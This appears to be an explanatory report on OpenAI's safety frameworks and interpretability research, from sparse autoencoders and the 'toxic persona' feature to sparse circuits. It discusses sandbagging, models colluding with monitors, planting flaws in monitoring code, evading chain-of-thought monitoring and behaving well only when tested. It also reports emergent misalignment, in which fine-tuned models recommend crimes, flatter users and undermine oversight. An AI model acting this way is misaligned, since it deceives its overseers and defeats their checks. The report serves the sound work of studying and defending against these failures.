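The framework also describes several dangers that would be much easier to assess with reliable evidence about a model's internals. OpenAI calls them Research Categories, which are capabilities that it is still studying and for which it gives only a "potential response". One is sandbagging, in which a model performs significantly differently in an evaluation than under real conditions, for example because it hides a dangerous skill from its testers.

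A detector that could tell whether a model lacks a capability or is hiding it would be very useful here. OpenAI proposes either to find a way of testing that overcomes the sandbagging or to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. Assuming an upper bound is reasonable when evidence is missing, and it does not require anyone to understand the model. But with very capable models, the bound could be high enough to trigger safeguards for skills the model does not have.

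A related category, "undermining safeguards", covers models that deceive people, collude with the AI systems that monitor them, or plant weaknesses in safety code. OpenAI says that if such a model is also High or Critical in a tracked category, the company's case for the safeguards should be robust to this behaviour, but it does not say what kind of evidence would establish that. Someone writing the case could use interpretability to look for signs of collusion, or monitors that the model cannot communicate with.

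### A worked example: a model rated High in cybersecurity

A model that could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets would rate High in cybersecurity. If OpenAI wanted to run thousands of copies of such a model as coding agents inside the company, version 2 of the framework would require High-standard security controls, such as strict limits on who can access the model. It would also require safeguards against misalignment, because this would be a large-scale internal deployment. If OpenAI later released the model to the public, it would need safeguards against misuse too.

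OpenAI's staff first identify how a misaligned coding agent could contribute to severe harm. For example, they might decide that it could attack another company's network during a task or hide a flaw in OpenAI's own monitoring code. For each danger, the framework lets them rely on one or more of five claims: that the model cannot act autonomously, that it has good values, that it follows instructions, that oversight would catch it, or that the surrounding system prevents it from doing harm.

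The staff cannot use the claim about ability, because the model has done well in tests of long autonomous tasks. They decide not to rely on its values or its obedience either, since they are unsure how it would behave in unfamiliar situations. That leaves oversight and the surrounding system, and their report might look like this:

| Danger | Claim | Safeguards | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model attacks an outside network | The system prevents it | Sandbox, limited internet access, few credentials | Testers try to break out, and the model is given weaker versions of the controls to defeat |
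| The model hides a flaw in monitoring code | Oversight catches it | A monitor model reviews each change, a person approves any that it flags, and a log records everything | Testers play a hostile agent, and the monitor must catch at least 95% of its attacks |

The safeguards and types of test all come from OpenAI's own tables, but the 95% threshold is invented. If the monitor catches 194 of the testers' 200 staged attacks (97%), it passes. The staff add an estimate of the remaining risk, including the six attacks that got through, and note any weaknesses in the evidence. Their report then contains everything the framework requires. The Safety Advisory Group could recommend the deployment, and the chief executive could approve it, without anyone having examined the model's activations.

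The report might still involve interpretability in the broad sense, because the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought. But a monitor that read only the proposed code changes would also pass the same test if it caught 97% of the attacks.

One strength of the plan is that the staff do not need to know whether the model is misaligned. They assume that it might be and test the safeguards against a deliberately hostile agent. The plan's main weakness is that this agent has to be at least as good at attacking the system as the real model would be. A model with superhuman hacking skills might get past the monitor in a way no tester had thought of, so a catch rate of 97% against human attacks would be weak evidence that the monitor would catch such a model.

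Interpretability would matter more if the staff had relied on the model's values. Suppose testers give the model 1,000 independent chances to do something harmful and it takes none. If it misbehaves with probability *p* each time, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% when *p* is greater than about 0.003. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the model misbehaves in no more than 0.3% of cases like these. A rate of 0.3% would still allow 3,000 harmful acts in a million tasks.

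The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work. If it can recognise a test and behaves well whenever it does, it will pass 1,000 or 100,000 of them, and the results won't show how it behaves elsewhere. Evidence about whether the model had recognised the test, or had considered the harmful act and decided to wait, would help a great deal, but the framework's examples of ways to test value alignment don't include it.

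OpenAI sets even fewer requirements for a model rated High in AI self-improvement, meaning one that helps the company's researchers about as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer. The only specific requirement it lists is security controls. It would normally ask for a report on misalignment safeguards only if the model could also carry out long sequences of actions without human direction. This is odd given the 2022 and 2023 plans, which treated the automated researcher as the system whose alignment mattered most.

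One objection to the human approvals in the example is that they may not last. The blogger thezvi argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that companies will face intense competitive pressure to take people out of the loop once they no longer contribute to it. An employee who has to approve hundreds of code changes a day, almost all of them harmless, would be an obvious candidate for removal. The safeguard would then depend on automated monitors, and it would matter more whether they could detect anything the model had not chosen to show. The argument is a prediction about incentives, and OpenAI could resist the pressure by making human approval a firm requirement, but the framework lists it only as an example.

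### Loss of control in the Frontier Governance Framework

The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 sets its threshold for severe harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, which is lower than the Preparedness Framework's threshold. It also has a separate category for loss of control, which OpenAI defines as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The category has three tiers, and the upper two explicitly mention monitoring.

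A Tier 1 model can deceive people only in narrow situations and with a lot of prompting. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring. A Tier 3 model is so stealthy that OpenAI could not reliably tell whether it was escaping human control, even by monitoring both the model and its chain of thought. OpenAI calls most of this scheme exploratory and says it may change substantially.

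The tiers define when OpenAI can no longer rely on reading a model's reasoning. Neither they nor the section on mitigations calls for evidence from activations, though it would be an obvious thing to want at that point. For finding out whether a released model needs more safeguards, OpenAI mentions classifiers, automated detection, human review, investigations, threat intelligence and expert advice. A classifier could take either activations or text as input. Tier 3 may also cover models that would defeat activation detectors, since its wording refers to monitoring "the model" as well as its chain of thought.

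Two of OpenAI's other practices could make interpretability more valuable under this framework, though neither requires OpenAI to use it. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. If it did the same for loss of control, a reliable way of reading a model's internals could keep a harmless model out of a higher tier. OpenAI also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that reasoning. For a model whose safety case rests on its chain of thought, one such condition would be the chain of thought no longer faithfully reflecting the model's reasoning.

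### When a model may be Critical

The Preparedness Framework's strictest rule applies to models that reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had no models at that level and had not written the standard. It expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold.

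OpenAI did not announce the rewrite until August 2026, when it already had preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI also said that most of the text dated from December 2023. It is unclear whether the new version was finished by early December 2026. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its safety-case practices, though that may be a separate document.

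OpenAI paused some of its work, and *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, called the condition for resuming "completely circular". Development must stop until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI decides what counts as adequate. The post acknowledged that a board committee reviews the process, but objected that outsiders would learn nothing even if OpenAI followed it perfectly, because OpenAI had never published the standard. It asked companies to publish their criteria before they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

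"Circular" is a little too strong, because the rule does force OpenAI to stop and write something down, and its staff and board can object if the result is too weak. But the critic is right that the rule places no public limit on what OpenAI may write, which leaves the role of interpretability open at the Critical level, where it might matter most. Under the rule in version 2, a Critical standard could require evidence that a model is not hiding dangerous plans, or it could require stronger sandboxes and better monitors like those in the worked example.

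### Safety cases and monitorability

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, concern training, an earlier stage than most of the Preparedness Framework covers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI warns that a case for an AI model will be hard to make as rigorous as one for an aircraft, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

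The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Interpretability could help with all three, though it is not one of the main headings. After an incident, for example, investigators would want to know whether a model misunderstood its instructions or deliberately ignored them. Its actions might look the same in both cases, but its chain of thought might settle the question. If not, its activations might help.

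In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI called monitorability "a core pillar of our safety cases" in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*. They used the word to mean how well people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether an action will cause harm. They said developers might do this by looking at actions or activations, and that OpenAI had so far also relied on the chain of thought.

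This statement is stronger than anything OpenAI says about interpretability in its principles or the Preparedness Framework, but it names a property as a pillar and leaves the choice of method open. For example, a safety case for a training run might claim that OpenAI would notice within half an hour if the model began to attack other computers. The company could support this claim with a network traffic monitor, a chain-of-thought monitor, or a detector trained on activations, and any one of them would suffice if it were good enough. A detector could also meet the definition by reliably recognising harmful actions, even if nobody could explain what it had recognised.

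The case therefore depends more on a model's internals when the alternatives are less reliable. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. Monitoring actions alone may reveal a harmful plan only once the model carries it out. If both methods became too weak, OpenAI would have to rely on activations or find a new method. It already uses activations, and *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as "Layer 0" of OpenAI's internal monitoring.

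OpenAI's other plans from November 2026 also prioritise monitoring models over explaining them. Its overview of frontier risk pairs internal deployment with alignment tests and close monitoring of behaviour. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and its models' alignment. One of them, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability and could provide evidence about the models' internals that the framework's own tests lack. However, this pilot does not require a favourable finding from Goodfire before OpenAI trains or releases a model.

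At about the same time, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI proposed rules that would also apply to other AI companies. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards each time their models reached an agreed threshold. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass. If the agreed test measured only how often monitors catch bad behaviour, a company could pass it without any interpretability research. A test that also required developers to explain why a model had behaved well would be much harder to pass with current methods.

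## What did OpenAI's research on features inside its models find?

Between June 2024 and December 2025, OpenAI published several studies that used sparse autoencoders to try to explain its models' behaviour from their activations. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into features that a person may be able to recognise. In 2024 OpenAI built a large catalogue of the features in GPT-4. In 2025 its researchers used a similar catalogue to work out why particular models had started to misbehave. Each time, OpenAI also suggested a safety use that went beyond the experiments.

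### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model handles far more concepts than it has neurons in a layer, but any one passage involves only a few of them. A report on a football match might involve sport, disappointment and the past tense, but not algebra or tax law. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that uses this fact to represent the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, then approximately reconstructs the activations from those features alone. Researchers don't specify the features in advance.

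Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the version that OpenAI used on GPT-4. Let *x* be the list of activations in one layer at one token. The encoder gives every feature in the dictionary a score and keeps only the *k* largest:

*z* = TopK(*E*(*x* − *b*))

Here *E* is the encoder's table of weights, *b* is a list of learned offsets, and TopK sets every score outside the top *k* to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

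*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, so *x̂* is a weighted sum of *k* directions plus the offsets. Training adjusts *E*, *D* and *b* to make the reconstruction loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² = (*x*₁ − *x̂*₁)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *x̂*ₙ)²

Suppose a layer has two neurons, both with activation 5, and the dictionary has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that *b* is zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. The scores are then 5, 5 and 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. If *k* is 1, only the 7 is kept, and the decoder produces 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 and 7 × 0.8 = 5.6. The loss is (5 − 4.2)² + (5 − 5.6)² = 1. Either of the other features would have reproduced one neuron's activation exactly and given 0 for the other, for a loss of 25.

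Earlier autoencoders limited the number of active features with a penalty in the loss rather than a fixed *k*. The penalty grew with the size of the scores, and researchers had to adjust its strength by trial and error. It also made the scores of the remaining features too small. TopK avoids both problems, but it makes the autoencoder use the same number of features for a full stop as for a technical term, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably not ideal.

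An autoencoder can have a low loss even if its features are meaningless. With an unlimited dictionary, for example, it could store a separate entry for every possible pattern of activations and reconstruct each one perfectly with *k* = 1, but nobody would learn anything about the model. Gao and colleagues therefore also tested the features in other ways.

### Sixteen million features in GPT-4

The largest autoencoder in OpenAI's June 2024 study of GPT-4 had 16 million features. The researchers trained it on 40 billion tokens' worth of activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4.

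Much of the researchers' effort went into preventing "dead" features, which stop activating during training and never recover. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in a large autoencoder died. The researchers reduced this by starting the encoder and decoder with matching directions, and by training the dead features to predict the error left by the live ones. In the 16-million-feature autoencoder, only 7% were dead. Anthropic had recently trained a dictionary of 34 million features, of which 12 million were alive.

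Reconstruction improved predictably as the researchers used more computing power. For GPT-4 they fitted this curve:

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × *C*^(−0.084)

*C* is the compute used to train the autoencoder, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. Always guessing the average activations would give an error of 1. Ten times as much compute multiplies the second term by 10^(−0.084), or about 0.82, so it removes only 18% of the error that more compute can remove. The remaining 0.09 suggests that some of the layer's activity does not break down into sparse features. Gao and colleagues thought part of this activity might be unstructured noise. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, so the method needs more compute as the models it is meant to explain get larger.

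To measure how much the autoencoder had missed, the researchers replaced GPT-4's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model as usual. GPT-4's predictions became about as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of its compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage with that caused by setting all the layer's activations to zero. Setting them to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The compute comparison is more useful for safety because the missing part includes much of what makes GPT-4 better than a far weaker model, and it could also include a dangerous skill.

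Many of the features were easy to recognise. One responded to phrases about people or things being flawed, others to the same concept in several languages, and others to technical ideas such as algebraic rings. But a plausible label can easily mislead. One feature responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "responds to the word 'stop'" scores well under OpenAI's 2023 method, even though the feature ignores most uses of the word. Gao and colleagues switched to a method that needs less computation and describes each feature as a set of short word patterns. This let them measure how often an explanation predicted activity that did not occur, but the method can capture only very simple patterns.

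The researchers also tested whether features affected the model's output. In GPT-2, removing a single feature had an effect equivalent to changing 10–14% of the possible next tokens, compared with 60% for removing a single channel of the original activations. The features' effects were therefore much more specific, as one would hope if they match separate concepts. When the researchers forced a profanity feature in GPT-2 below zero, the model swore much less, though it still sometimes copied swear words from the prompt.

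OpenAI acknowledged that many features showed no clear pattern or also responded to unrelated text, and that its researchers had no good way to check their interpretations. It said a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features. The autoencoder also covers only one point in the network, so it does not show how GPT-4 computes a feature or what later layers do with it. The researchers used passages of only 64 tokens, too short to contain a deception that unfolds over a long task, and Gao and colleagues noted that this length might not bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

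In its announcement, OpenAI said it hoped the features would soon help it monitor and steer its models, and that it planned to test this on frontier models. It hoped interpretability would eventually increase trust in powerful models by "giving strong assurances about their behavior". The experiments support the short-term hope much better than the long-term one. A single good feature can be enough to detect or change one behaviour, as the profanity test suggests. An assurance that a model is *not* planning something would need a nearly complete dictionary, and this one left out a great deal.

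Later research gave autoencoders a narrower role. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and reported mixed results from steering models with autoencoder features instead of directions found by simpler methods, which usually start from labelled examples of the behaviour and its opposite. Combinations of several features seemed to work best, and newer work suggested that autoencoders might match the simpler methods if researchers chose the features more carefully. In 2026, *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent papers, still counted the need to interpret an autoencoder's dictionary of features as a drawback.

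A simpler method may therefore work just as well if a developer already knows what to look for and has examples. Autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows which concept matters, as was the case when OpenAI began its next major study.

### Why bad advice about cars led a model to suggest robbing a bank

Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of coding answers that contained security flaws, and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example from a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user who needed money fast asked for ten ideas, the model's list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

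Wang and colleagues, all at OpenAI, wanted to know how common this was and what caused it. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and maths, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked the copies 44 open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the replies for malicious intent and for encouraging illegal or unethical acts.

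The original GPT-4o and the copies trained on correct answers were not misaligned. Copies trained on bad advice about maths, science, health or cars gave misaligned replies 56% to 71% of the time, and a copy trained on insecure code did so about 20% of the time. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment on average than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to filter out of training data.

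Misalignment also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues took the result as a sign that the training was drawing on something already in the model. The model's chain of thought sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in place of its usual role as ChatGPT, which hinted at what that something was.

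The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to look for such a persona in GPT-4o. They trained it on a middle layer of the base model, before any chat training, and it had 2.1 million features. They then followed four steps:

1. Run the 44 questions through GPT-4o before and after it was fine-tuned on bad advice, and rank the features by how much their average activation rose.
2. Take the top 1,000 and steer the original GPT-4o with each by adding the feature's direction to the activations at every token.
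3. Keep the features that cause the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the replies incoherent, and check that subtracting them makes the misaligned models behave better.
4. Read the texts that activate those features most strongly, to find out what they represent.

This left ten features. The strongest, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, including a Nazi war criminal and a villain in fan fiction. It also responded to jailbreaks that ask the model to take on a persona. Several of the other features related to sarcasm.

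Adding the toxic persona feature raised the original GPT-4o's misalignment score from 0 to 57%. Subtracting it removed almost all of the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code and some from the one trained on bad legal advice. This is much stronger evidence than the correlations in the 2023 neuron experiment, because the researchers changed the feature in both directions and the behaviour changed accordingly.

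Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining, some of them nasty. When a developer fine-tunes it on bad advice, the easiest way to fit the new data is to become more like a character who would give such advice. That character would do other bad things too, so the model becomes worse in general.

The toxic persona is only part of the explanation. When the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with it, the model recommended illegal acts in 54% of the relevant tests but scored 0% for factual errors. The models trained on bad advice made factual errors in 61% to 92% of the same tests. Steering with other features, such as one for sarcasm and satire, did produce some factual errors. Wang and colleagues said they had a limited understanding of how the features relate to particular behaviours, and that researchers might need to study circuits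 to learn more. OpenAI also acknowledged that steering strongly enough to produce misalignment sometimes made replies incoherent or caused them to end abruptly.

The misalignment was easy to remove. The researchers fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code on 120 examples of secure code, in 30 batches of four. Its misalignment score fell from 17.7% to 0.1%, with the remainder due to one ambiguous reply. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, reduced the score to 0.5% after 35 batches.

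Retraining did not remove all of the misalignment. In a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour were still above their original level after 180 batches. The model retrained on health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so retraining that reduces misalignment in general may leave the original fault in place. Wang and colleagues warned that so little retraining might not correct other kinds of misalignment.

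A developer who noticed the bad replies could have fixed them by retraining the model on good examples, without using an autoencoder or knowing about the toxic persona feature. For safety, the feature is therefore most useful if it helps developers notice problems that ordinary tests miss.

### Could the toxic persona serve as an early warning?

OpenAI said in its announcement that its methods, "while preliminary", could lead to a general early-warning system for misalignment during training. It also suggested using the methods to predict how a set of training data would affect a model, and to check that features for good qualities such as candour stayed active.

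The best evidence came from mixing correct and incorrect data. The model became misaligned once a quarter of the health advice was incorrect, or three quarters of the code. But the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was incorrect, while the misalignment score was still 0%. A developer watching the feature could have found the bad data before the model gave any malicious replies in the tests.

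The toxic persona feature also responded to a problem that the researchers had not used to find it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking in coding tasks. The model still scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the feature was more active in it than in a model trained on honest solutions. Other tests did detect misalignment, with the reward-hacking model undermining human oversight in 45.7% of the relevant scenarios, compared with 22.9% for the honest one.

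However, in all these experiments the researchers knew which feature to watch because they had already studied models that were obviously misaligned. Wang and colleagues said their case was relatively easy because the bad behaviour was known and common, a grader could recognise it, and they compared models before and after a short, narrow round of fine-tuning. In a full training programme, thousands of features might change for harmless reasons.

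The researchers also tried a harder version of the search, ranking the features using only the training data and not the 44 test questions. The toxic persona and the three main sarcasm features were still among the top 100. That is encouraging, but someone would have had to read descriptions of all 100 features and decide which were worrying. They also did not know how to test whether a feature causes bad behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

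False alarms could be a serious problem for a general system. If each of the 2.1 million features had a one in 10,000 chance (an invented figure) of a large but harmless rise during a training run, a system that monitored them all would raise about 210 false alarms per run. Models trained on correct advice did not trigger the toxic persona, but they too had only brief, narrow training, so they are weak evidence of how many false alarms a full run would produce.

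The study shows that one known feature can give advance warning of one kind of misalignment, and perhaps of some related kinds. OpenAI had not built, or claimed to have built, a system that could warn of unknown kinds of misalignment.

### Tracing bad answers back to features

OpenAI's next studies refined the search for features that cause bad behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, December 2025) pointed out two weaknesses in the earlier method. The method ranks features by how much they change during fine-tuning, but the features that change most do not necessarily cause the bad behaviour, so it can miss the most important ones. It also needs two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves.

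Their alternative, called attribution, needs only one model. They gave a misbehaving model the same prompt several times and collected pairs of good and bad answers. For each feature, they then wanted to know how much less likely the bad answer would have been if the feature had been at its average strength. To measure this exactly, they would have had to run the model again for each of about two million features. They estimated it instead with this formula:

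*δ* = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

Here *a* is the list of activations at one token of the prompt, *ā* is their average over many other prompts, and *d* is the feature's direction. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The gradient *g* measures how a small change in each activation would affect the loss, which is lower when the model is more likely to give the answer in question.

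Suppose a feature has a strength of 7 on this prompt and 2 on average, and each extra unit lowers the loss of the bad answer by 0.1. Then *δ* = 0.1 × (7 − 2) = 0.5. Returning the feature to its average would raise that loss by about 0.5, making the bad answer about 0.61 times as likely. If each extra unit raises the loss of the good answer by 0.02, its *δ* is −0.1. The difference between the two values, 0.6, measures how far the feature pushed the model towards the bad answer. The researchers averaged this difference over the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs of answers.

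A feature gets a high score only if it is unusually active and affects the answer. A feature at its average strength scores zero, even if it could have had a large effect. The estimate also assumes that each unit of a feature's strength has about the same effect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warned that the estimate can be poor when this assumption is false, so they checked the 100 highest-scoring features by steering with them.

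The researchers tried the method on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers, and on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have, using 148 pairs. In both cases, more of the new method's top 100 features could change the behaviour than of the 100 chosen by the older method, and the average effect was larger. They did not find this surprising, since they had designed attribution to look for causes.

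The researchers were surprised that the same feature came first in both cases. This feature, which they called "provocative", responded to heated political argument and was associated with words such as "outrage", "unacceptable" and "evil". Adding it to well-behaved models increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature they compared.

This result makes the June explanation seem less certain. Recommending crimes and flattering users seem to be quite different faults, yet a single feature could produce both. The two faults may share a cause, such as a general tendency towards dramatic replies, but a feature that can produce both may not be the usual cause of either. The feature's name is also based partly on GPT-5's descriptions of the texts involved, so it does not establish what causes the behaviour.

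Dupre la Tour and Mossing made a modest claim for safety, presenting attribution as a way to debug misaligned answers, and their results support it. Attribution narrowed about two million features to 100 candidates, many of which affected the behaviour. But a developer must collect examples of the bad behaviour before using it, so it does not reveal unknown faults.

A companion post from the same month, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at features that became less active after training on bad advice. The company called the strongest of these the "assistant persona". It responded to explanatory writing that sounds much like ChatGPT and was especially active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Turning it back up reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, with fewer than 1% of replies incoherent. All the other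 features that could repair the models made them less coherent.

However, turning down features of this kind in a healthy model often had little effect. OpenAI concluded that they protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona and similar features drive it. This gives some substance to its earlier idea of checking that good features stay active, because a developer could watch for a drop in the assistant persona as well as a rise in the toxic one. But replies also became more creative and abstract when the researchers turned the assistant persona down, so a drop might have a harmless reason, such as a user asking for a whimsical story.

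In January 2026, a post on the same blog approached the remaining problem of unknown faults without using features. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) described how reasoning models could find and diagnose a model's misbehaviour from users' responses. For example, if a user protests that the model has deleted the wrong file, another model can detect the complaint and identify what happened. This can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but only after the model has made the mistake with a real user. Features would still have an advantage if developers could use them to detect faults before release.

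### What OpenAI hires interpretability researchers to do

OpenAI described its longer-term aims for this work in a job advertisement posted in March, *Researcher, Interpretability* (2026). It said that its interpretability team studies the internal representations of deep learning models to understand how models behave and to build models whose representations are easier to understand. OpenAI has pursued the second aim by training sparse models from scratch. According to the advertisement, the team is "particularly interested" in using what it learns to make powerful AI systems safe.

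The duties are mostly research. OpenAI asked applicants to develop their own research plan in mechanistic interpretability, publish new techniques and build the infrastructure to study models at scale. Their research should aim for "demonstrable usefulness and/or long-term scalability", so it could include work that might not be useful for years, provided it could eventually work on very large models. OpenAI also told applicants that they would play a critical role in keeping future models safe, but it did not make them responsible for any particular safeguard or for approving a release.

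In *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, an advertisement for a neighbouring team, OpenAI said that the team's monitoring systems were already in use on the company's largest reinforcement learning runs. That team also does speculative research, but it had a tool that was catching misbehaviour at the time. OpenAI mentioned no comparable tool in the interpretability advertisement.

OpenAI has continued to fund this research and kept recruiting for it after dissolving the Superalignment team. An undated OpenAI advertisement for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Interpretability* offered between $310,000 and $460,000 a year and placed the team in Safety Systems. OpenAI's careers page lists an interpretability researcher under Alignment, next to a position for chain-of-thought monitorability. The advertisements do not show how many people work on interpretability or how much computing power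 they get.

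## Why did OpenAI describe sparse circuits as a bet?

OpenAI announced its sparse models on 13 November 2025 in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*. A short passage in the post, headed "How we view interpretability", is the company's most explicit statement on the subject. It defines interpretability as "methods that help us understand why a model produced a given output" and compares two such methods.

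OpenAI wrote that reading a model's chain of thought is already useful because the reasoning of current models seems informative about concerning behaviour such as deception. But it called relying fully on this "a brittle strategy" that might break down over time. It said mechanistic interpretability had been less useful so far, but that a complete account of a model's computations would need fewer assumptions and so deserve more confidence. OpenAI warned that the path from low-level details to complex behaviour was much longer and more difficult.

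OpenAI hoped that interpretability would improve oversight and give early warning of unsafe behaviour. It said that this would complement scalable oversight, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to make it fail). OpenAI was therefore not claiming that its safety work would fail without reverse-engineering. The argument is strongest when reverse-engineering is treated as insurance. It may add little to what monitors already catch while chains of thought stay informative, but it could be extremely valuable if they stop being informative and researchers have made it work by then.

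OpenAI used the word "bet" twice. Its "central research bet" was that a network with many more neurons, but only a few dozen connections for each, might be easier to understand. It also called the work a "very ambitious bet" because these small models were still far from a full understanding of its most powerful ones. The evidence for the first bet is now fairly good, but OpenAI's own results give reasons to doubt that the method can scale to frontier models.

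### Training a model with few connections

In an ordinary "dense" network, each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and most neurons seem to do several jobs. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders try to separate those jobs after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried instead to keep the jobs separate from the start. Leo Gao, the lead author, had also led the study of GPT-4's features. The team worried that circuits built from features skip over computations that researchers only partly understand, so they may reflect the researchers' method as well as the model.

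The models in the new study resemble GPT-2 and were trained on Python code written by versions of GPT-4. After every training step, the researchers kept only a limited number of the largest weights in each table, ignoring plus and minus signs, and set the rest to zero. If a table held 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the limit were two, they would keep 0.9 and −0.7. A weight set to zero can return if a later step makes it larger than one of those kept. The limit starts high and usually falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

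Each extra neuron used for a concept takes up some of the model's limited connections, so training favours models that handle each concept with a few neurons.

To find out whether this had worked, the team wrote 20 simple Python tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. A circuit was made of nodes, which are very small parts such as single neurons, and edges, which are the nonzero weights that connect them.

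The search gives every node an on-off switch and adjusts the switches to minimise:

task loss + *c* × *k*

Here *k* is the number of nodes left on and *c* is the penalty for keeping each one. The researchers usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%, since *e*^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86. Switching a node off freezes its activation at its average over the training data. A neuron that averages 0.4 would then produce 0.4 on every prompt, so its output would carry no information about the prompt.

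The circuits passed both tests in OpenAI's definition. They still did their tasks with everything else frozen, and the model did very badly when the researchers removed only the circuit. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model equally good at predicting code.

### How the model closes a quotation

A Python string must open and close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double. After reading the last word of a string, a model therefore needs to determine which type opened it.

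At each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer can read and add to. Each position in this list is called a channel. Attention heads move information between tokens by comparing a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, then copying a "value" mostly from the tokens whose keys match best.

Gao and colleagues found that the model closes strings in four steps:

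1. At the opening mark, one channel registers a double quotation mark and another registers a single one.
2. Two neurons in the first layer combine these channels into two new signals. The "quote detector" is positive for either kind of mark. The "quote type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head finds the opening mark, ignores the words in between and copies the type of the mark.
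4. If the copied value is positive, the model writes a double mark. If it is negative, the model writes a single one.

To illustrate the third step with invented numbers, suppose the query is 6 and the detector is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The head's attention to the opening mark is then *e*⁶ / (*e*⁶ + 9), or about 0.98. If the classifier is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head copies about +0.98 for a double mark and −0.98 for a single mark, which clearly distinguishes the two.

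The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It involves five channels, two neurons, and, inside the attention head, one query-key channel and one value channel. There are more nodes than parts because reading from a channel and writing to it count as separate nodes.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only nine of them. The others may matter for other tasks, but the team thought 41 was few enough that someone might have been able to work out the circuit without knowing the task in advance. When they checked the nodes against all the training data, only some had exactly one meaning.

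### Lists and variables

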